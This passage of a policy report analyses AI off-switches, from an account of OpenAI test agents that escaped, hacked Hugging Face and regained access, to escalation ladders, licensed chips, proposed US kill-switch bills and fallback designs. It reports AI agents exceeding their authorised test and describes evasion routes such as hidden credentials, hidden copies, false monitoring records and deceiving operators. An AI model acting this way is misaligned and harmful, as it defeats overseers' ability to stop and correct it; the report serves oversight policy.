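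It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The alert was accurate, and staff had already traced it to a hacking test, but they misjudged how serious it was. The rule would have helped only if they had paused in response to the alert even though they thought they understood its cause.

People also have to respond to alerts. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if the staff on duty don't. Gruetzemacher recommends similar automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidental loss of control, such as several AI systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow. He compares them to the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. A circuit-breaker is quick to reset, so a false alarm causes less disruption, and companies can install one now without much political resistance.

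For a system that deliberately resists control, Gruetzemacher instead recommends measures that people authorise one after another, each more drastic than the last. Some of them, such as shutting down power stations, would do too much damage to trigger automatically. But requiring human approval gives the system time to adapt and a chance to influence whoever must approve the next step.

If a company refuses to stop its system, the government may have to force it to. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system quickly enough. Realistically, officials would have to force a shutdown through the courts, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals, including bills to require off-switches,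 focus on who should decide to shut a system down and include too little on how to do it.

### Carrying out the order

The white paper describes six escalating responses to an out-of-control AI system. The first is monitoring, and the other five are ways of stopping the system. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
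|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords and keys | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on computers the developer doesn't control |
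| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force others to disconnect it from networks | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the site's operator | They miss a connection, or the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut the site's grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

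The ladder looks like six chances to stop a system, but the same cause can break several rungs. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might need to cut the power:

- the developer is unwilling to act;
- the developer is unable to act;
- the AI has turned the company's own monitoring and credentials against it;
- people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

A capable AI could cause all four failures by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge. The failures would then be closely connected, so multiplying their separate probabilities, as in the 66% example, would overstate the off-switch's reliability.

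Some companies already sell tools for the second rung. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, an agent or a company's whole account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. That would be harder to guarantee for an agent that had obtained credentials elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did.

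Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify. In their example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments from them. It sends the firm false activity records, so the firm's monitoring doesn't detect the attacks. The developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gives the developer no control over the firm's version or the hardware.

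A small incident wouldn't justify cutting the power. If an AI system threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, but backup power and copies elsewhere could still keep the system running. That leaves a middle range of cases that could cause great harm but would be unlikely to lead directly to extinction. Stopping the system in such a case might still prevent extinction if it would otherwise have gained the abilities it needed for a takeover.

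The white paper lists five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the computers running the agent, unresolved legal and institutional questions, and on-site backup power. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so there are more places to search, and they are smaller and less conspicuous than the sites where companies train models.

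Backup power is a practical obstacle to an off-switch because it is designed to keep data centres running through power cuts. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it did so after data centres lost their grid connection. Less authoritative sources describe similar cases in Virginia. In February 2025, about 40 data centres switched to backup generators after a fault on a power line, according to Awesome Capital (2026). That summer, a substation fire left some data centres on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb, in *Data Centers and Outages*. Data centres can also change to backup power quickly. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes 3.1 gigawatts of demand near Washington moving to backup in about 30 seconds.

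Generators eventually need more fuel, so officials could still shut a site down by blocking deliveries, but that might take days. Other sites may barely use the grid at all. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports on 12 projects that plan to generate most of their power on site. Their announced capacity totals 10.6 gigawatts. Some may never open, and one faces a delay that could last years, but cutting the grid connection would not stop any that do open.

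### Chips that need a licence

Changing the chips themselves would avoid some of these problems. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid "operating licence". A regulator could then stop an AI system by withholding the licences for the chips it runs on.

If the licences for a system's chips expired after a short time, the system would stop unless someone renewed them. Officials would not need to enter a data centre, find every internet connection or wait for the generators to run out of fuel. Expiring licences could also make it harder for the system to restart on other licensed chips. But they would do little to help people notice the danger, and someone would still have to decide not to renew them.

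The idea remained a proposal in September 2026. Versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS thinks engineers would have to make them much harder to circumvent. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all such chips, and an international off-switch would need similar cooperation. The Indian Express reports that the design changes could take years, partly because they must not slow the chips down. Chips already in use would remain a way around the licence unless engineers could add the mechanism to them.

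A central authority that can disable chips would be a target. Hackers who gained control of the licences could shut down services that people depend on, and an AI that gained control of them could keep its own chips running. The Indian Express raises a similar concern that off-switches in software could make AI systems more vulnerable to attack.

### Keeping it off

A shutdown can appear to succeed but fail later. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service after 5 July, but agents found another way onto the internet within three days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left behind.

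Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which stops a system from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes the threat before people restore power and networks. If the threat remained, restoring them would bring back the conditions that made containment necessary. After an accident, disabling the link through which several AI systems were reacting to each other might be enough. But a system that deliberately resisted control could leave dormant copies on many devices and return later, or persuade people to let it back.

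Someone would therefore have to establish that no copies remained before restoring services, which could take much longer than the shutdown. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything running on the family of models involved, but on 29 July it found another version inside the company. Finding copies on other people's computers would be far harder.

Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of extinction, has explored three options beyond an off-switch for countering an AI system that has spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, damaging electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and deploying specialised AI against it. The first two would do enormous damage to societies that depend on computers.

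### Which routes to extinction does an off-switch cover?

An off-switch is most useful against takeover by a misaligned system, because such a system has to keep running while it gathers money, equipment and control. The switch works only if people notice the system, decide to stop it and carry out the order before it can put itself out of reach, for instance by moving copies to computers that nobody can find. OpenAI began its shutdown more than eleven and a half days after agents reached the internet on 8 July. Cutting that delay to an hour would help against a system that needed a day to escape, but not against one that needed ten minutes.

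Misuse is harder to stop with an off-switch. A company can cut off a customer who is using its model to design a pathogen, but it can't take back instructions that the customer has already received. It also can't switch off models that people have downloaded and run themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026) describes a hacker who allegedly used AI models developed in China to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. An American shutdown order would not have shut down copies of those models running outside the United States.

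In a war, a government could switch off an AI system that was giving false warnings or escalating the conflict. But in some nuclear crises, the government would have only minutes to recognise the error, and it might hesitate to turn off a military system while an enemy kept its own running. Switching the AI off also wouldn't correct false beliefs that leaders had already formed.

People may lose influence to AI gradually, without an emergency that would prompt anyone to use the off-switch. Gruetzemacher counts this as a form of accidental loss of control, in which people may become so dependent on AI that they can't collectively decide to turn it off. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, describe AI as rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States. The more that essential services rely on AI, the more disruptive switching it off would be, so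 people could be unwilling to use an off-switch even if it still worked.

An off-switch stops helping against takeover once a system can reliably hide until it is too late, control the people or equipment needed for a shutdown, or move elsewhere faster than people can respond. Colgan and colleagues accept the last of these limits, saying that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers before people detect it and order a shutdown. They also say that some agents already seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, so some kinds of system may be close to this limit.

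How much an off-switch lowers extinction risk therefore depends on the first system that attempts a takeover. If it is only moderately capable, people might stop it early, though another developer could later build a more dangerous one. If AI abilities jump quickly, the first serious attempt might come from a system that is too fast or too well hidden to stop. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this possibility seriously and describes faster shutdown mechanisms as perhaps "a minor palliative".

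Gruetzemacher is more hopeful because people can make escape harder before an emergency happens. He suggests physical controls for rapidly shutting down energy infrastructure, and hardware that requires secure authorisation before autonomous systems can operate. These would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence couldn't overcome. He also argues that credible preparations could deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making it less certain of success. That would work only if the AI risked being caught while it waited. Otherwise, a patient system might delay its attempt until the off-switch no longer mattered.

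## What do the proposed off-switch laws cover?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline without a law written for that purpose. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

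Members of Congress have since proposed laws that would require companies to keep a working off-switch, but they disagree about whether officials should be able to order its use.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Lieu joins the leadership of a new Democratic majority.

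The bill applies to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer that technology to others, for example as a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide such systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterwards.

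Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each company to keep the technical ability to:

- stop a model from running;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend any account or pattern of use that risks a serious incident, breaks the law or violates the company's terms;
- shut the whole system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder responses, such as slowing a model down, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability or moving services to a backup. These measures would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk, and would match its severity and urgency.

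The government could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". Outside testing, any of these would count:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- a system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
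- a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Three of the four do not require deaths or financial damage, so an order could come before a disaster, provided someone had noticed the system's behaviour.

The Secretary would decide whether a covered incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any order would have to be proportionate. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, because the bill doesn't give officials their own switch. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where feasible and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

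A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Fines under the bill could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company would owe $500 million after 25 days, which equals the minimum annual revenue at which the bill applies to a company.

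The bill is less strict about whether the switch works. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The bill itself doesn't require companies to test their switches, though CISA could add tests in its rules. Without tests, a company might discover only during an emergency that its switch was broken, and still avoid a fine if it then fixed the switch within 30 days.

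### Would it have applied to the incidents its sponsors cite?

Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the dispute over Anthropic's models, saying it "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the attack may have hastened the bill's introduction but can't explain most of the drafting.

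It is doubtful that the bill would have covered the attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but this one began in OpenAI's test of its models' hacking skills. Red-teaming means trying to expose a system's flaws. The government could argue that the test legally ended when the agents escaped and broke into another company. That argument would be strong if the exemption covered only red-teaming, which the bill defines as taking place in a controlled environment. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so OpenAI could say that the agents were still taking its test.

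OpenAI could also dispute that its agents were pursuing an unintended goal, since they were trying to solve the test, as the company wanted, though by means it had not authorised. The government could reply that the bill's examples of lost control include subverting a monitoring mechanism. But officials might have to settle these questions while an attack was under way.

The Anthropic case matches the bill's criteria even less closely. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Roll Call reports. The published account mentions no deaths, no $100 million loss and no attempt by the model to hide or resist shutdown. The bill refers to a system that changes its own safeguards, but in this case people had got past them. The bill would have required Anthropic to be able to shut Fable 5 down, but it probably wouldn't have let Homeland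 Security order a shutdown over a dangerous weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

The reporting deadline would also have come too late. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so its report would have been due by 4 August, 22 days after Hugging Face cut the agents off. Even if the 15 days had started with the monitoring alert of 27 June, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July, the day after the agents first obtained confidential information.

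Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would shorten the reporting deadline to seven days and extend reporting to dangerous capabilities, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, the opinion piece on Lieu's website. Counting from the June alert, that deadline would have been 4 July, before the agents reached the internet on 8 July. But OpenAI's staff had judged the June activity harmless enough to continue, so they might not have reported it under either bill.

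### Models that stay inside the company

These gaps matter because a developer runs a frontier model internally before releasing it. The developer tests the model and may use it to write software or help build the next one. During that period, a misaligned model could have access to valuable code, many chips and its own weights. The most important step to prevent is the model copying itself to outside computers, and if that happened before release, a law that applied only to products would take effect too late.

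The House bill could be read to cover internal models. Its definition of covered technology mentions only the cost of computing power. Offering systems to third parties is part of the definition of a covered company, although Broadband Breakfast describes it as a condition on the systems themselves. A company that sells one qualifying model might therefore have to be able to shut down all its qualifying models, including unreleased ones.

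The bill could also be read more narrowly, because the company must offer and earn money from "such technology". If that phrase means the particular model in question, the bill would not cover an unreleased model. It also would not initially cover a model released in January, because that model earned nothing the year before, and it might not qualify until the following January. Frontier developers replace their models so often that some models could be exempt for most of their time on the market.

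Neither reading covers a company that builds a powerful model but sells nothing, or a military or intelligence agency that builds its own system, because they wouldn't have the required revenue.

Exempting testing makes sense because developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to find it, and a company might test less if it faced a shutdown order whenever a test revealed such behaviour. Congress could keep the exemption for behaviour that stays within the test environment and remove it once a system reaches computers outside the agreed test. It could also explicitly cover internal use. CISA might be able to make some of these changes by rule, because the bill requires it to consider a system's capabilities as well as its deployment. But the bill lets CISA update only the definitions of covered companies and technology, not the definition of an incident, so CISA probably couldn't remove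 the testing exemption.

### Other bills and laws

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it an off-switch. The developer would be responsible for deciding when to use it. Kennedy worries that a system able to improve itself could escape effective human control.

In September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his off-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the bill's open-ended requirement might cover search engines and software that helps doctors prescribe drugs, according to A News. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could delay action. Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to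 The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. The bill could still go through the Senate's ordinary process.

Under Kennedy's approach, the developer can act without waiting for a federal decision, but this doesn't help if the developer is unwilling to act. The requirement applies to selling a model, so it also appears not to cover models that companies use only internally.

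The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, focuses more on the period before a model's release. According to the opinion piece on Lieu's site, the bill would give developers duties that vary with their size, including risk-management plans and continuing assessments, and would set a national standard for audits and incident reports. These measures could help someone notice a dangerous model while it is still inside the company.

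As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let states keep stronger protections, but Broadband Breakfast found no revised bill text a week later. The difference matters if federal law leaves gaps that a state is willing to fill.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader off-switch bill, Senate Bill 1047. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to stop the training and every copy of the model under its control. The bill therefore covered the period before release, which the AI Kill Switch Act may miss. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller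 ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the $100 million threshold in the House bill.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, including by interrupting them with a "stop" button or something similar. High-risk systems include those that companies use to manage critical infrastructure or choose whom to hire. The requirement depends on how people use the AI, so Article 14 doesn't cover a general model merely because it is powerful. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and most research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

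### Objections to a government off-switch

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, fears that officials would abuse the power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says that a mandatory switch for any communications technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". People now use AI to find information and to write, so a shutdown order could restrict speech. Congress considered emergency powers over the internet in 2010 and abandoned them partly for this reason. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* adds that the Trump administration would decide when to use the new power.

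The sponsors' best argument for the bills is that the government has already shut models down. Lieu's office calls the use of export law in June awkward and wants a clear authority and process. The House bill would require a specific kind of incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and it would let companies go to court. These protections are better than those of an improvised export order. However, the bill leaves the Commerce Department's existing powers in place, so an administration that found the new process inconvenient could use export controls again.

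The triggers are also a concern. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it is dangerously unclear who would activate an off-switch, what it would shut down and when that would be justified. The House bill is clearer about who than about what or when. Its definition of lost control could include an agent that does something trivial its user didn't ask for, and the bill gives officials little guidance on what counts as an AI system's "intention" or a "high-stakes context". The response would have to be proportionate, but a government looking for an excuse to act could probably find an incident. The testing exemption might also stop a well-meaning government from acting in a serious case.

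Thierer also thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately in a real emergency. The Hugging Face attack is evidence for this, since OpenAI, the company responsible, didn't know its agents were involved until a week after the attack had ended. The Secretary would have known less than OpenAI, and would have had to consult two other officials before issuing an order.

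This objection doesn't apply to the duty to maintain an off-switch, because companies could use the switch without waiting for an order. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. A legal duty would matter most for a company that would otherwise let its controls lapse or sell its model in a way that gave up control. It would change less at OpenAI, which shut its agents down in July, though too late, without such a law.

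Finally, Thierer objects that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, and he fears the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, expects the bill to help them, because developers who can control their agents will release them faster and win customers in riskier fields. Neither offers evidence about off-switches specifically. If Beall is right, the bill could speed up the spread of more capable AI, which would offset some of the safety the bill provides.

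### How much of takeover and misuse would these laws reach?

| Law or proposal | Status | Main power or duty | Reach against takeover | Reach against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce used them in June 2026 | Officials can cut off foreign users | Can force a model off the market, but the developer may keep running it | Can remove a risky model from public use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee in November 2026 | Large companies keep an off-switch; officials can order its use after an incident | Released models from the largest companies; internal models are uncertain | Companies can suspend accounts; an order would usually require deaths or heavy losses |
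| AI Emergency Button Act | Paul blocked quick passage in September 2026 | Sellers build an off-switch and decide when to use it | Models on sale in the US, if the developer is willing to act | The developer may be able to cut off access |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in 2026 | Developers assess risks and report incidents | Could expose danger before release | Could expose dangerous capabilities before release |
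| California Senate Bill 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | Developers can stop training and all copies they control | Released and unreleased models above the threshold | Copies under the developer's control |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted in 2024, with high-risk duties applying later | People can interrupt high-risk systems | Little, because it covers particular uses | Little, because a malicious user wouldn't press the button |

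The AI Kill Switch Act has the right triggers for a takeover attempt, but its scope is uncertain. A system preparing to take over might well hide its abilities, interfere with shutdown or try to obtain its own weights, all of which the bill lists. But it would probably do these things first inside the company that built it. If 60% of takeover risk came from systems that escaped before release, a narrow reading of the bill, under which it applies only to released systems, could cover at most the other 40%, and less once foreign and smaller developers were excluded. Senate Bill 1047 had much better coverage because its duties began before training.

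Coverage is also limited to what a company controls. The House bill is directed at companies that operate and sell AI, and it gives Homeland Security no general power over the internet carriers or electricity suppliers that would have to act if a system escaped to other computers. In the hacking example from Colgan and colleagues, the mid-sized firm running the agent would probably earn too little to qualify, and under the firm's licence the developer already had no control over the agent. The bill doesn't make clear whether a developer would have to keep control of models it licenses this way.

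The laws cover less of the risk from people misusing AI. The House bill would require companies to be able to suspend a customer who was breaking the law, which could interrupt someone designing a pathogen over several weeks. But an attacker's actions don't count as a covered incident until the consequences are severe, unless the model also hides something or pursues its own goal. With a pathogen, the government might therefore be unable to order a shutdown until ten people had died, when the attacker no longer needed the model.

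The bill also does little about downloadable models beyond directing CISA to consider how companies distribute the weights. In the interview described in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued that the bill was urgent because of hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights the developer keeps.

Some of the bill's supporters don't claim it would deal with the risk of extinction. Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI in the United States, called it a step in the right direction and said more work is needed to address the risk from superintelligent AI. The bill could still prevent a takeover by a released model if its developer was able to stop it but reluctant to do so.

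## Do fallback systems and simpler rule-based systems help?

An off-switch is easier to use if something else can do the AI system's work. If a hospital relies on an AI system to set drug doses, nobody can safely turn it off unless the staff or another system can set the doses instead. A fallback system needs a trigger that shows something is wrong, a switch that hands over the work, a substitute that people have good reason to trust, and a test that the main system must pass before it is used again.

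Another option is to use the simpler system all the time. Both measures mainly prevent accidents, but they could also lower extinction risk indirectly, by making people more willing to shut down a dangerous system while they still can.

### The "safe fallback" proposal

A tentative proposal for "safe fallback" applies this idea to general-purpose AI. Regulators would require companies that provide AI services to build and test fallbacks in advance, at their own expense. The argument is that a company earns the revenue from keeping its system running but bears only part of the damage from a catastrophe, so it may wait too long to switch the system off. The proposal was partly a response to an incident in early 2024, when GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, began producing nonsense and OpenAI took about seven hours to fix it.

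The proposal's main example, written before GPT-5 existed, is a hypothetical company that uses GPT-5 to watch for cyberattacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are working together to launch an attack, so nobody can trust the model with defence. OpenAI warns its customers and immediately sends their requests to GPT-4, rewording the instructions to suit the older model. It also makes its misuse detectors more sensitive, while the company brings in human security experts to support GPT-4. OpenAI restores GPT-5 only after stopping the attack, finding the cause and fixing it. OpenAI and its customers would have planned and tested all of this beforehand.

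Some services can wait much longer than others for a substitute. A self-driving car might need one within seconds, but students could manage without an AI tutor for days. For the most urgent services, companies would probably have to keep spare chips ready with the substitute already loaded.

The proposal compares this to requiring hospitals to have backup power. That supports making providers pay for a backup before an emergency, but an AI fallback is harder to design. A hospital starts its generator because the power has failed, whereas an AI company might have to shut down a system that still appeared to work well. A generator also supplies the same electricity as the grid, but GPT-4 might miss attacks that GPT-5 would have caught, and in the example it would be defending against GPT-5.

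Safe fallback would do much less against a misaligned system running on servers that its developer doesn't control. It could still stop such a system from sending difficult tasks to a stronger model inside a company. It could also let officials shut down whole data centres with less harm to the public. But if downloadable models keep improving, dangerous systems might soon be running in many places where no company could replace them.

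Developers might also have to go back to a much older model that was too weak for much of the work, if they found that every model from the previous five years might be misaligned. A more recent substitute might share the main system's flaw. For example, the same trick might get past the safeguards of both. In either case, the only trustworthy substitute might be a specialised system, ordinary software or people.

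### How engineers switch to a simpler controller

Engineers already have a design for machines that need both high performance and safety. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle behind it in *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001), where he proposed using simple software to recover from the failures of complex software. He also questioned the common belief that software becomes more robust when engineers build it in several different ways.

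In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but engineers can't guarantee that it is safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the two other components, a simple controller for dangerous situations and a monitor that determines when to switch to it. The complex controller can be a neural network because the machine's safety doesn't depend on it.

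The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before an accident becomes unavoidable. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains how engineers choose the moment. Engineers define a safe region, made up of states of the machine that rule out bad outcomes such as collisions, and within it a smaller recovery region, made up of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The monitor switches when the machine reaches the edge of the recovery region.

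Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour, towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes reduce its speed by 6 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 900 ÷ 12, or 75 metres. If switching controllers takes half a second, the car travels another 15 metres before it begins to brake. The monitor must therefore start switching when the obstacle is still 90 metres away, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

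Passenger aircraft use the same principle. Jackson and colleagues describe how the Boeing 777 has a complex controller that performs well in many conditions and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier, simpler design. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists three levels of computer control for Airbus aircraft from the A320 to the A380 (normal, alternate and direct), plus a mechanical backup. The level of electronic control can drop if a flight computer, an instrument that supplies it with data, or two hydraulic systems fail.

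In the traditional design, once the simple controller takes over, it never returns control to the complex one, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). Their version allows "reverse switching" back to a neural controller and retrains that controller to make it safer. They tried it on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

The backup controller doesn't always have to be simple either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. This is encouraging for AI fallbacks because nobody can verify a large language model in advance. But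 engineers still have to define a collision and predict where each aircraft will go for the checks to work.

### Why the design doesn't carry over to open-ended agents

The Simplex design is hard to apply even to a car on an ordinary road, because the monitor has to detect what is in front of the car. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor can't do all three. In falling snow, for example, a laser sensor picks up reflections from snowflakes. A simple monitor might brake for the snow or, if engineers made it less sensitive, miss a motorcycle. Software that could distinguish snow from a motorcycle would probably be too complex to verify.

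Their solution is to make the complex controller prove that each action is safe. To keep driving, it must give the monitor a set of laser readings showing that the road ahead is clear. The sensors sign the readings digitally, so even a malicious controller couldn't forge them. The monitor only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding it.

This works because the danger is physical and sensors can measure it. But an AI agent with internet access might send emails, write programs and make payments, and nobody has a formula for which combinations of these actions are safe. The same email could be a routine request or the first step in a fraud. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) finds that even for physical machines, testing and verification can't fully establish safety in open environments.

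The agent's actions may also be irreversible. Braking removes the danger of a collision, but a substitute agent can't retrieve a copy of the model's weights that the first agent has already sent to another country. The monitor would have to stop the first agent before it sent the copy, and that step might look harmless at the time.

A misaligned agent might also work against the monitor, whereas a faulty flight computer doesn't try to conceal the aircraft's altitude. An agent that wanted to avoid replacement could behave well until it had a way around the switch. Retraining it after each failure could teach it to avoid detection instead of making it safe.

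The Simplex design can still protect particular machines from an AI system. Engineers can set safe limits for the pressure in a chemical tank or the dose from an insulin pump, and a verified controller can enforce them whatever the AI is trying to do. This matters for extinction risk because, according to RAND's analysis, an AI trying to cause extinction would need control over dangerous physical systems. The protection would fail if the AI altered the monitor or persuaded someone to disable it.

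### Replacing AI with rules or narrow systems

A rule-based system that runs all the time doesn't need a monitor to trigger it. Engineers can sometimes also prove that the program follows its rules, but proofs take a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating system core with about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof, which took 25 to 30 person-years. Careful development is costly even without a proof. NASA's flight software has cost more than $1,000 a line, compared with $10 to $50 for conventional software.

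Proving that software is correct is worth the expense for a railway signal or an emergency valve, where a small program can prevent a disaster, but it would be too expensive for most of the work that companies now give to AI. A proof also covers only what engineers can specify. They can require a signalling system never to let two trains onto the same section of track, but they can't write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian. Carmakers therefore use machine learning for that task, and a rule-based replacement would perform much worse.

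Narrow AI is a compromise because a system that only reads X-rays can't write software or plan a cyberattack, though it may still make mistakes that nobody can predict. The safe fallback proposal suggests research into such specialised systems, and perhaps a rule that only they may run critical infrastructure.

Competition favours general agents, because a company can adapt one agent to many jobs instead of buying a specialised program for each. A general agent can also handle cases that the designers of a rule-based system didn't foresee. Companies without one would have to employ people for those cases or accept worse results. This pressure varies, though. A legal article on Mondaq points out that older AI models can do some business tasks as well as the newest ones, and more cheaply.

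Replacing AI with ordinary software in a power station would remove the AI's authorised access, but an AI could still break in. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Simple software could therefore make accidents less likely but still be vulnerable to an AI running elsewhere. Verified software on an isolated machine would give much better protection.

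### Tools instead of agents

Some people would apply the same idea to frontier AI as a whole by building tools instead of agents. A tool answers a question or does one limited task, and a person decides what to do next. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for this approach in 2012. He used the example of Google Maps, which works out a route but has no goal of getting the driver to the destination.

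A tool with no long-term goals would have no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown. People could also check its advice before acting on it. For example, a research tool could suggest a new drug without ordering the chemicals or running the laboratory. If it failed, scientists would lose its suggestions but still control the work.

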